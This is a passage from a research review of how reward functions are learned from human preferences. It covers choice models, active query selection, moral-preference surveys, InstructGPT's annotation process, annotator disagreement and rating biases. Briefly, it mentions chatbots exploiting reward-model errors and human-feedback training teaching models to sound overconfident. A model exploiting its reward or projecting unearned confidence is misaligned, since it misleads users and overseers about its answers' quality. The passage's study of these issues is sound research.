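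The second assumption is that the learner keeps making random errors of a known kind. It follows the same choice rule as in Jeon and colleagues' work, with reliability $\beta$, but applies the rule to its current estimate of the rewards, which approaches the true rewards over time. The observer can now recover the sizes of the rewards from how often the learner chooses each option. Early, uninformed choices gradually lose their influence on these frequencies. If the learner watches thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, and $\beta$ is 1, thrillers are worth about 1 point more.

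The result depends heavily on $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 2, the same viewing record would imply a difference of only half a point. As with the gamble, the observer learns the size of a preference entirely from the choices the learner makes against it, and so has to know how those choices come about.

Both assumptions also require fixed rewards for the learner to discover. This suits the delivery study, where participants were still learning a map designed to make the best route hard to find. It suits the kidney surveys less well, because some participants changed their minds about whether an attribute should count at all, and nobody can tell whether their later answers were closer to a true reward.

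### Training people to fit the model

When a response model describes people badly, researchers can look for a better model or try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach with the delivery van. They tested three interventions, each with one version meant to steer people's answers towards partial return and another towards regret.

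The first displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. The second taught people to calculate one of these quantities, corrected their practice comparisons and then asked them to apply that quantity. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

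The researchers also ran a version of the training experiment in which people learned the method on the delivery map and then judged clips of a spaceship, where the rewards were different. The table shows the share of answers that the intended model predicted in the control and intervention groups.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return: control → intervention | Regret: control → intervention |
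|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The control groups support the earlier finding, since regret predicted more of their answers than partial return in every experiment. Rewording the question moved people towards partial return but hardly affected their agreement with regret. (The paper's summary table marks the regret wording as an improvement in accuracy, but the detailed figures show a slight fall.)

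The large effects of showing the quantity warrant some caution because the groups judged different mixtures of pairs. In the group that saw partial returns, 46% of the pairs included a clip that ended early, compared with 21% in the control group. Some of these pairs are probably easy to predict because reaching the destination is worth so much. The training and rewording experiments avoided this problem by giving every group the same pairs.

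Their weakness is the small sample of ten participants, who gave about 50 answers each. The significance tests compare answers rather than people, so two or three participants with unusual habits could have shifted a result. The gains in accuracy from training, about 22 points for partial return and 7 for regret, are in the expected direction, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the failure of regret training on the spaceship task to fatigue. People trained in regret found it harder to focus than those trained in partial return, with average ratings of 2.4 and 1.2 on a scale where 7 means "very difficult". But 2.4 is close to "very easy", so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. The control group already followed regret 73% of the time, which also left less room for improvement.

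The effects of wording were harder to predict when the map included random outcomes. In a version with tunnels that led to random places, the improvement of nine or ten points disappeared. Asking about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, though this drop could be statistical noise. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people count lucky outcomes. It raised agreement with the intended model by less than two points, but significantly improved the fit of the regret model, which ignores luck.

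Better agreement with a response model did not always lead to a better reward function. Training people in regret helped the computer learn rewards that produced near-optimal driving. Training them in partial return made the results worse than in the control group, which the researchers attribute to partial return's identifiability problems. People who follow that model faithfully stop considering where the van is heading, so their judgements no longer carry that useful information.

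### Whether the interventions change what people want

One objection is that if a designer trains people to answer in a certain way, their answers will reflect what they were taught. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward.

Their experiments are not a strong test of this claim, because the researchers had taught every participant the rewards beforehand, so nobody had their own values about the van for the training to distort. The researchers address a related concern, that the interventions just taught people more about the rewards. They argue that one group's answers would then have fitted both response models best, but each group's answers fitted its own model best. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people's own preferences would stay the same after such training.

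A survey at the end of the training experiment gives more direct evidence. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. On the spaceship task, the averages were 6.6 and 4.8, yet the people trained in partial return gave answers that matched their rule 86% of the time, so they evidently followed a rule they did not fully accept.

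This partly supports the researchers' reply, because the training had not persuaded these people to adopt the rule as their own view. But it also means their answers no longer showed which clip they preferred. The question on the form after training was "which path has the highest score so far?" Someone can answer that by arithmetic, without having any preference, but only if they know the rewards. In most real applications, the rewards are what the designer is trying to find out.

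Rewording the question is easier to defend, because a person who reads "Which path reflects better decision-making?" can see what the designer wants to know and answer from their own judgement. The designer then has to interpret the answers with a response model that matches the question.

A fairer test would use a task people already have opinions about, such as how closely a car should follow the one in front. Researchers could ask one group about immediate outcomes and another about decisions, then learn a reward function from each group's answers using the response model that matches the question. If the wording affects only how people express their preferences, the two reward functions should lead to the same driving, and both groups should be equally happy with it.

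The reply is weakest where people construct their preferences while answering, because there may be no underlying reward to leave unchanged. The gambling experiments suggest that people sometimes do this. Training can also hide a fault in the response model. If researchers taught participants in a kidney survey to give points for each attribute and add them up, an additive model would fit the answers much better, but the researchers would no longer find out that some people ignore a two-year difference in waiting time, or count dependents only if they are young.

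## Robots that choose which question to ask next

In most of the studies so far, researchers fixed the questions in advance or drew them at random, so many of the answers taught the program very little. On the easy pairs in the kidney surveys, for example, about 99% of answers favoured the same patient. In active elicitation, a program uses the answers it already has to pick the next question. Christiano and colleagues tried a rough version, asking people about clips on which their reward predictors disagreed, but it was not reliably better than choosing clips at random. Robotics researchers have developed a more exact version for reward functions with only a few weights.

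### Ruling out weights in a driving simulator

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) tested the idea on a simulated car. The reward for a drive $\xi$ is $w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists five features: staying on the road, keeping to a lane, keeping up speed, pointing along the road and avoiding the other car. The program has to learn the five weights in $w$. Each question shows two short drives, A and B, with the same starting situation and the same moves by the other car.

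The program starts by treating all weight vectors up to length 1 as equally likely. Let $\varphi = \Phi(A) - \Phi(B)$ be the difference in features, and let $I$ be $+1$ if the person picks A and $-1$ if they pick B. After each answer, Bayes' rule with the Bradley–Terry model gives the new distribution

$$p(w \mid I) \propto p(w)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-I\,w\cdot\varphi}}.$$

Suppose that, under one candidate set of weights, A is worth 2 points more than B. If the person picks B, the rule multiplies that candidate's probability by 0.12. A candidate under which B is worth 2 points more keeps 0.88 of its probability. The program then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The answer has made the second candidate more probable relative to the first. Because people make mistakes, the rule never reduces a candidate's probability to zero.

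Before the rescaling, the probabilities add up to less than 1. Sadigh and colleagues call the missing part the volume removed, and their program picks the question that removes the most volume in the worse of the two cases. If $f_\varphi(w)$ is the multiplier for the answer A and $f_{-\varphi}(w)$ the multiplier for B, it solves

$$\max_{\varphi}\; \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[1 - f_\varphi(w)],\; \mathbb{E}[1 - f_{-\varphi}(w)]\,\big\}.$$

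The volume that answer A would remove equals the probability that the program gives to answer B, and vice versa. The program therefore looks for a question whose two possible answers have probabilities as close to 50% as possible.

Choosing questions one at a time could remove less volume than planning them all together. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), the thesis that covers this work, bounds the loss. Apart from errors in sampling and optimisation, the program removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible plan if it can ask three times as many questions as that plan.

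### What the driving study found

The first test used a simulated person with known weights. The researchers measured the average cosine between the program's candidate weights and the true ones, which starts at 0 and is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The program did better than one that drew two candidates from the current distribution and showed the best drive for each. It also did better than one that picked questions from a fixed set instead of constructing new drives.

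Sadigh reports both differences as significant at p < 0.0001, but the tests use 2,000 paired measurements, which is consistent with ten runs of 200 questions each. If so, the measurements within a run are far from independent. In the worst case, where each run counts as one observation, the advantage over the fixed set would be barely significant. Constructing new drives stopped helping when the program could ask about any combination of feature differences, without having to find drives that produced them.

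In the second test, real people answered ten questions each. They then rated drives based on their learned weights, on slightly altered weights and on heavily altered ones, and preferred those based on the learned weights. This time the program started from a reference distribution instead of from scratch, so some of the good driving may have come from that distribution rather than from people's answers. Most participants also ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh attributes this to the limited features and simulator, and concludes that the study doesn't yet show that people can use the method to personalise a car. Ten answers may also have been too few to move the weights far from their common starting point.

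A later study, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), collected more answers. Ten people answered 150 questions for each of two tasks, driving and tossing an object into a basket. The program picked questions by volume removal in batches of ten, so people didn't have to wait while it computed each new one. About 70 answers were enough to produce driving that looked safe and sensible, and this time people's cars differed somewhat. But 70 questions is a lot to ask of a new robot owner, especially if some are impossible to answer.

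### Questions that nobody can answer

Suppose a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the one its owner prefers. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better would split the possibilities in half, but the owner can't see the difference, so the answer would be little better than a guess. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show a flaw in volume removal.

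Bıyık and colleagues also prove that a useless question can maximize the expected volume removed. With two options, that volume can never exceed one half, and a question that shows the same drive twice always reaches this limit because every candidate set of weights predicts a 50–50 answer. They conclude that volume removal works in practice only because the computer usually fails to find the best solution and returns a more useful question nearby instead.

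The proof applies to the logistic multiplier. To speed up sampling, Sadigh's program replaces it with $\min(1, e^{I\,w\cdot\varphi})$, which leaves candidates that agree with the answer unchanged. Under this rule, comparing two identical drives removes nothing, so a program that also used the rule to choose questions would avoid such comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues compared their method with the logistic version, so their results may not apply to every program called volume removal.

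### Measuring what an answer teaches

Their alternative is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce the program's uncertainty about the weights. For a question $Q$ with answer $q$, this is

$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w, Q)\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. An answer with two equally likely outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that is certain has an entropy of 0. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even with the person's weights known, because the person might still hesitate or make a mistake. A good question has a large first term and a small second one, so the program can't predict the answer but the person can easily give it.

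For example, suppose only two sets of weights are possible, cautious and hurried, each with a probability of 50%.

| | Two near-identical drives | Two clearly different drives |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A if the person is cautious | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of A if the person is hurried | 50% | 10% |
| Program's overall prediction for A | 50% | 50% |
| Expected volume removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Program's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
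| Person's own uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

Volume removal scores the two questions equally. But after the first question, the program still gives each set of weights a 50% probability, whatever the answer. If the person picks A in the second question, the probability that they are cautious rises to 90%.

The calculation relies on the response model to predict which questions are easy. In the Bradley–Terry model, a question is hard only when the two scores are close. People in the kidney studies also hesitated for other reasons, such as both options being good, and choosing questions by information gain would not avoid those questions unless the response model included such reasons. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person.

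### Trying the easier questions on people

In simulations with 100 random sets of weights on each of four tasks, information gain learned faster than volume removal and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. The researchers then recruited 15 people for simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task in random order, half chosen by each method, without knowing which method had chosen each question.

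Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. They also reported that they couldn't tell the two options apart in several of the volume-removal questions. This happened significantly more often than with information gain in driving and tossing, but the difference wasn't significant with the robot arm. At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants compared the behaviour learned from each method's questions and preferred the behaviour learned from information gain.

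The last result matters most, because an easy question is no use if the robot learns nothing from the answer. But it comes from a single comparison per person and task, after only 15 answers for each method. Two design choices may also have made the difference between the methods larger than it would be in other settings. The computer searched a fixed list of 500,000 questions for the best one, so it was less likely to miss the useless questions that score highest under volume removal. Participants also ranked the features by importance first, to help them answer consistently, which probably made their answers fit a weighted sum of those features better than they otherwise would.

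Participants always had to choose one of the two options. Bıyık and colleagues tested an "About Equal" button only on simulated people, who used it according to the Rao–Kupper model of ties. The button reduced the number of wrong answers for both methods. It also helped volume removal, because identical pairs were no longer the best possible question, but information gain still learned faster. With the threshold the researchers chose, a simulated person shown two equally good options presses the button only 46% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. Real people might use the button quite differently, as the coin flips in the kidney study suggest.

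### When to stop asking

A program can also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, such as one for the time an answer takes, and stop when no remaining question has a gain larger than its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues call this rule optimal. In the example with cautious and hurried weights, suppose each question has a penalty of 0.25 bits. The first question gains 0.53 bits, so the program asks it. Whichever answer it gets, one set of weights now has a probability of 90%. A second question of the same kind would gain only 0.21 bits, so the program stops.

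The proof, however, compares stopping with asking a series of questions fixed in advance. A program that can react to the answers does slightly better by continuing. The second question loses 0.04 bits on average after its cost, but 18% of the time its answer will contradict the first one and return the program to 50–50. A third question would then gain 0.53 bits at a cost of 0.25, for a net gain of 0.28. Multiplied by 18%, this adds 0.05 bits on average, more than the 0.04 lost. The difference is tiny here, and the rule is still a sensible approximation, but it tends to stop too early when a surprising answer would make the program uncertain again.

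### Larger reward models

All these methods require sampling candidate reward functions in proportion to their probability. This is easy when the reward function has five weights but very hard when it is a neural network, which may have thousands or millions of weights. Christiano and colleagues instead used disagreement among several networks, but each extra network adds computing time.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, propose a method that needs less computation. They train a network briefly on a small set of answers and record how its weights change. They then find the few directions that account for most of the change and assume that the remaining uncertainty lies along them. The program keeps a normal distribution over positions in this small space and updates it after every answer with an extended Kalman filter,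 a standard tool for tracking a quantity from imprecise measurements. It can then get another candidate network just by drawing a point from the distribution.

The reduction is large because a normal distribution needs a table of how every pair of weights varies together. That table would have 100 million entries for a network with 10,000 weights, but only 10,000 entries for 100 directions. On two standard collections of recorded robot behaviour, the method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives for the same number of answers, and it ran much faster. Robots trained on the resulting rewards did about as well as those trained with the other methods. These results don't show whether people would find the questions easy.

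### Active questions about moral choices

Asking fewer questions would especially help in surveys about kidneys, where each choice takes about ten seconds and people get tired. But every method above assumes that the person has fixed preferences, that the program uses the right kind of function and that errors are limited. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who violated these assumptions, one assumption at a time.

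They compared random questions with two active methods. One asks about the pair closest to the boundary where the fitted rule switches from one patient to the other, so, like volume removal, it selects close calls. The other is a Bayesian method based on information gain. The table shows how active questions performed relative to random ones.

| Simulated person | Active questions compared with random ones |
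|---|---|
| Errs mostly when the patients are close in value | Bayesian method learns faster |
| Uses slightly different weights for each answer | Learn faster |
| Uses very different weights for each answer | No faster |
| Changes preferences early on, few attributes | Bayesian method recovers and soon does better |
| Changes preferences drastically, many attributes | Similar or worse |
| Follows a rule that the program can only represent badly | Similar |

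After a number of answers, the simulated people changed their preferences by simplifying their rule, making it more complex or replacing it. Keswani and colleagues attribute the poor results to the active methods' dependence on earlier answers. The earlier example shows how this can happen. After two answers that both point to cautious weights, the program gives those weights a probability of 98.8%. Another question on the matter would gain only 0.03 bits, so the program will ask about something else. If the person later becomes hurried, the program is unlikely to ask a question that would reveal the change, whereas random questions continue to return to the subject by chance.

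A program that models a person's preferences with the wrong kind of function asks the questions that would be most informative if that function were right. In one simulation, the person followed a short decision tree, checking one attribute first, for example, and considering others only in some cases, while the program fitted a weighted sum. Even perfect questions can then lead only to the best-fitting weighted sum, which still makes many wrong predictions. The interviews about kidneys suggest that this mismatch is realistic, because some people used thresholds or a strict order of priority.

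Keswani and colleagues also cite evidence that actively chosen data are tied to the model used to choose them. A researcher who discovers halfway through a survey that people use thresholds can fit a better model to the existing answers if the questions were chosen at random. But questions chosen to fit a weighted sum may leave out the cases that would show where the thresholds lie.

No people took part in these simulations, so they show when active elicitation would fail but not how often it does. We can't tell which row of the table applies from the average instability in the kidney surveys. If people mainly waver between patients of similar value, the Bayesian method should still save questions. If their weights vary widely from one day to the next, it may save none. A cautious survey designer could choose most questions actively and the rest at random, using the random ones to check the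 fitted model and look for changes of mind.

### Telling people what the robot doesn't know

A robot often has evidence before it asks its first question, and that evidence can be misleading. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may avoid the laptop but forget to keep the mug away from people. A program that assumes the demonstration was equally careful in every respect will infer that distance from people hardly matters, and will use its first questions to correct that mistake.

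In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) first sort the features into those the person taught carefully, those the person seems to have neglected, and those irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table. A statistical test on the demonstrations identifies the neglected features, and a language model identifies the irrelevant ones. The program then adjusts its distribution over the weights. It keeps what it learned about the carefully taught features, treats all weights for the neglected ones as equally plausible, and sets the weights for the irrelevant ones close to zero. Questions chosen for information gain then focus on the neglected features, because their weights are the most uncertain.

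The robot can also explain each question by telling the person which features it is uncertain about and asking them to focus on those when comparing the two movements. In simulations of a robot arm, the adjusted distribution beat the usual starting point by up to 30.8%, with the largest gains after only a few questions. In Merker and colleagues' study with real people, the adjusted distribution and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than using either alone.

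The explanations change the response model as well as the question. Once the robot has asked someone to focus on distance from people, the program treats their answer as if they had ignored everything else. Suppose one movement keeps the mug further away but also tilts it, and the person chooses the other because they don't want to spill the coffee. The program would treat this as evidence that they don't mind the mug being close to people. The approach resembles the attempts by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues to make people fit a response model, and it depends on people being able to follow the instruction.

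Using explanations also gives the first sorting of the features a lot of influence. If the language model wrongly dismisses a feature, the person's answers have no effect on that feature's weight, because the program assumes that nobody was considering it. Without explanations, the answers can gradually correct the mistake.

### Asking in words

Every method described so far can learn only about features that someone has already listed. If a passenger gets carsick when the car changes lanes too often, the program in the driving study can't learn this, no matter which drives it picks. The simplest remedy is to ask people for their reasons. Merker and colleagues cite earlier work in which the robot also asks which feature made one movement better than the other, although the person still has to pick from a list.

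A language model can write its own questions instead of choosing them from a list. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), language models interviewed people about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to break a moral rule, and what counts as a valid email address. The model could ask open-ended questions or make up borderline cases for the person to judge. A language model then used the conversation to predict the person's decisions on new cases. The conversations were often more informative than examples people labeled or instructions they wrote themselves. People also said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

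"Often" leaves room for exceptions, and the comparison doesn't show that open questions work better than asking people to compare well-chosen drives or robot movements, which are hard to describe in words. A program that learns from people's stated reasons may also give weight to attributes that they ignore when choosing between two patients, as some people in the larger kidney survey seemed to do. This is a fault only if the designer wants the program to follow people's choices rather than their words.

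Researchers could also use open questions to find relevant attributes and comparisons to weigh them. In the first kidney survey, dependents were not selected as an attribute because few people thought of them. A language model could have asked the others a follow-up question, then used their replies to decide which attributes to include in the comparisons. But a follow-up question can also give people an idea they didn't already have, as the kidney interviewers found when they mentioned survival on dialysis. A program that asks each person different questions could influence each person differently, and the researchers would need to keep every conversation to find out whether it had.

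## Paid annotators comparing chatbot answers

Chatbot developers mostly pay annotators to read several answers to the same prompt and choose the best, which is a simpler task than answering interview questions. The people who judged video clips had a short written rule for each task. But a chatbot annotator may judge a poem, an answer to a medical question and a piece of code in one afternoon, and the guidelines can't settle every case.

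### How OpenAI collected rankings in 2022

The best-documented case is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked sample answers, and the researchers favoured those who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts and named the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

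The guidelines asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Annotators had to put helpfulness first when they labelled the data used to train the reward model. When they evaluated the finished model, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers "really care about".

For each prompt, an annotator saw between four and nine answers, rated each from 1 to 7 and then ranked them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. Because rankings are always transitive, these comparisons can't record any circular preferences an annotator might have, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers encouraged ties but dropped them before training.

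The researchers then trained a reward model on these comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. At first, they shuffled the pairs from all 33,000 prompts together, and the model overfitted after one pass because the 36 pairs from one ranking largely repeat each other. Keeping each prompt's pairs together prevented the overfitting. They then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for departing from its initial behavior, which limits how far it can exploit the reward model's errors.

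The annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

### What 73% agreement means

Pairs of these annotators agreed on the better answer 72.6% of the time. In a second group, which OpenAI hired without the screening test, pairs agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening didn't obviously make people more consistent with each other. Both figures come from one team and from models much weaker than today's.

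It is also hard to tell from an agreement rate why people disagree. Suppose each annotator independently picks the more popular answer 84% of the time on every pair. Two annotators then agree 73% of the time. They would also agree 73% of the time if everyone was unanimous on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. A perfect reward model could predict 84% of individual choices in the first case but only 73% in the second. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the annotators who had supplied the training data, which could be close to the best possible accuracy or well short of it. They couldn't measure how much annotators disagreed on most pairs because, to save money, they had collected only one annotator's judgement on each of them.

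The reward models predicted the choices of annotators outside the training group with 69.6% accuracy, almost as well as for those inside it, so the scores weren't peculiar to a few individuals. They might still not suit the public, since everyone in the test had come through the same agencies and read the same guidelines. Of the 19 annotators who answered a survey about themselves, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

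### How developers collect preferences now

Current practice is harder to describe because companies publish much less about it. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that covers developments up to 2026, Lambert calls data collection the most opaque part of training a modern chatbot. Buyers and vendors agree on detailed guidelines that outsiders normally don't see, and contracts often forbid releasing the data. A typical contract costs about $500,000, and the buyer throws away much of the first batches while working out what to ask for.

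The questions annotators answer have changed less. According to Lambert, almost everyone still trains on pairs of answers, with each comparison reduced to one chosen and one rejected answer, and uses ratings as a supplement. Annotators for Anthropic's early Claude models compared answers on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one. Companies also collect feedback from users. ChatGPT sometimes asks users to choose between two answers shown side by side, and other products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, has built a business on users' comparisons, with revenue of about $100 million a year.

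Automatic checks have replaced part of the annotators' work. A program can check whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and developers can use the result directly as a reward or pair a correct solution with an incorrect one for training. To make a preference pair for instruction following, they can ask a model to describe the ocean in lower-case letters, ask again without that condition, and record the first answer as better if code confirms that it meets the condition. Lambert reports that such pairs can work better than human judgements of quality in these narrow areas. People are still needed to judge things that have no single correct answer, such as the tone of a reply or which of two poems is better.

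AI judges have taken over some of this work. Zeng and colleagues describe evaluation by either human raters or a specialised language model as standard, and some public datasets include an AI annotator's verdicts alongside the human ones. It is unclear from outside how much the companies rely on AI judges for training, and Lambert lists the balance between human and AI feedback as an open question.

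### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets with several human judgements per pair of answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

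They then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair can have several causes. The table leaves out three categories about refusals.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
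| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| How to refuse a request | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. In response to a prompt to pretend to be a database server, one chatbot answer described such a server and the other imitated its command line. An annotator could reasonably prefer either.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, though. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading each pair, and nobody asked the annotators. Three researchers who labelled the same pairs agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was just under 0.6). They also looked only at pairs on which annotators had disagreed. Most pairs differ in length, including many on which everyone agrees, so a difference in length doesn't show that length caused the disagreement. The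 frequency of disagreement doesn't rule out carelessness either. If each of four annotators had a 12% chance of picking the less popular answer, at least one would pick it on about 40% of pairs.

Better evidence comes from the pairs where annotators strongly preferred different answers. These pairs made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, and they are hard to explain as close calls. Asking the same annotators again a week later, as in the kidney surveys, would help separate lasting preferences from mistakes.

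The categories also don't show how much of the disagreement better guidelines could remove. Annotators might disagree about length because their tastes differ, or because nothing on the form indicated whether the user wanted a short answer. A rule could settle either dispute, but where tastes differ it would overrule some annotators' preferences rather than just supply missing information.

### Differences that people don't notice

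Annotators may also share the same values and guidelines but fail to notice what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true difference between two answers by the attention it receives. If $\Delta$ is how much better an annotator would find answer A after careful study, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\eta + \beta\Delta).$$

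Here $\beta$ measures attention to this pair, and $\eta$ covers influences unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers. If $\eta$ is zero and 60% of annotators choose A, then $\beta\Delta$ is 0.4. The difference $\Delta$ could be 0.4 with an attention of 1, or 4 with an attention of 0.1. A reward model will treat both as a small difference. In the second case, one of the answers might contain a serious error that most annotators overlooked.

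Uneven attention can even reverse the learned order. Suppose answer C gets a fact wrong. Answer B states the right fact in nearly the same words, so the error is easy to spot. Answer A is better still, but its layout is so different that the error in C is easy to miss. In Xing's example, careful study would give A a value of 2, B a value of 1 and C a value of 0. If attention varies suitably across the pairs, 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C, so the majority picks the better answer in every pair. But with 100 votes per pair, A wins 120 votes in total and B wins 128. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answer with more wins higher, so B gets the highest score.

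Xing looked for signs of limited attention in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of winning should sum to zero around any cycle of chatbots. The part that didn't cancel accounted for 4.2% of the variation, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where it arose only by chance (p = 0.008). However, the misfit is tiny, and counting ties as half-wins raises the p-value to 0.06. Xing also acknowledges that voters with different tastes could produce the same pattern, so the test is weak evidence for limited attention in particular.

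A second dataset measures attention more directly, though on a much simpler task. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing therefore recommends recording how long annotators take. But anyone looking at the bars could see the difference, whereas an annotator comparing chatbot answers may overlook a false claim and answer quickly and confidently. The short time would then wrongly suggest that the comparison was easy.

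### What annotators reward by mistake

If people overlook errors at random, enough votes will eventually reveal the better answer. More votes may not help if something makes everyone overlook the same errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone has this effect.

The first experiment tested what an overall score captures. One group of online workers rated 900 texts for quality from 1 to 5, and another checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less, perhaps because a refusal is obvious and a false claim takes effort to check.

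Hosking and colleagues then gave language models hidden instructions to write in an assertive or a cautious tone, and collected judgements on 1,500 new texts. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. The workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in the assertive texts. They found more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks aren't fully independent, but a bias would have to be large to reverse the direction of these results.

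Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. This figure is harder to interpret, because better answers may be right to sound more confident. The researchers also found that Llama 2, which was trained on a great deal of human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. This is consistent with the worry that training on human choices teaches models to sound confident, but the models differed in many other ways.

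In a newer experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants judged chatbot answers about medicine, gardening and maths that carried a confidence label. Answers labelled "high confidence" got an average accuracy rating of 3.77, against 3.62 for "low confidence". Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the label affected ratings as much as correctness did, and both effects were small.

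The way an answer appears can affect how people judge it. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compares stored answers that appeared at once with answers that unfolded on the screen. When the same stored text appeared at once, voters tagged it "complete" 23 percentage points less often, relative to the rival answer, and "incorrect" 7 points more often, a difference the text itself can't explain.

The evidence on length is more mixed. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) finds that Chatbot Arena votes favour answers that are well formatted, wordy and confident, but also factually correct. A longer answer may contain more useful information, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that voters are making a mistake. Length was also the most common cause of disagreement in the study by Zhang and colleagues. People can therefore prefer long answers on average even when many of them want short ones, and a chatbot trained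 on the average will annoy those people.

Replacing people with AI judges would probably make these biases stronger. *Feedback Forensics* reports that on MultiPref, expert annotators rewarded such traits least, non-experts more, and a GPT-4-based annotator most. That model dates from 2024, and newer judges may behave differently.

### One score for people who differ

Even perfectly careful annotators cause a problem if they want different things and the reward model's input doesn't identify who is answering. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the model, including the annotator's identity, mood and reading of the guidelines.

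They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the options by their Borda count. This is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below. With $n$ options, the average version is

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b),$$

the share of its comparisons that option $a$ wins. The proof assumes unlimited answers, with every pair equally common.

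The result holds because the fit described earlier makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If $a$ has a higher score than $b$, the model predicts that $a$ usually beats $b$ and that $a$ beats every other option more often than $b$ does. So $a$ has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. The chatbot can mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for their studies. Most users come from wealthier families and would rather read something else. The table extends this example with invented values and two other topics, essay tips and campus tours.

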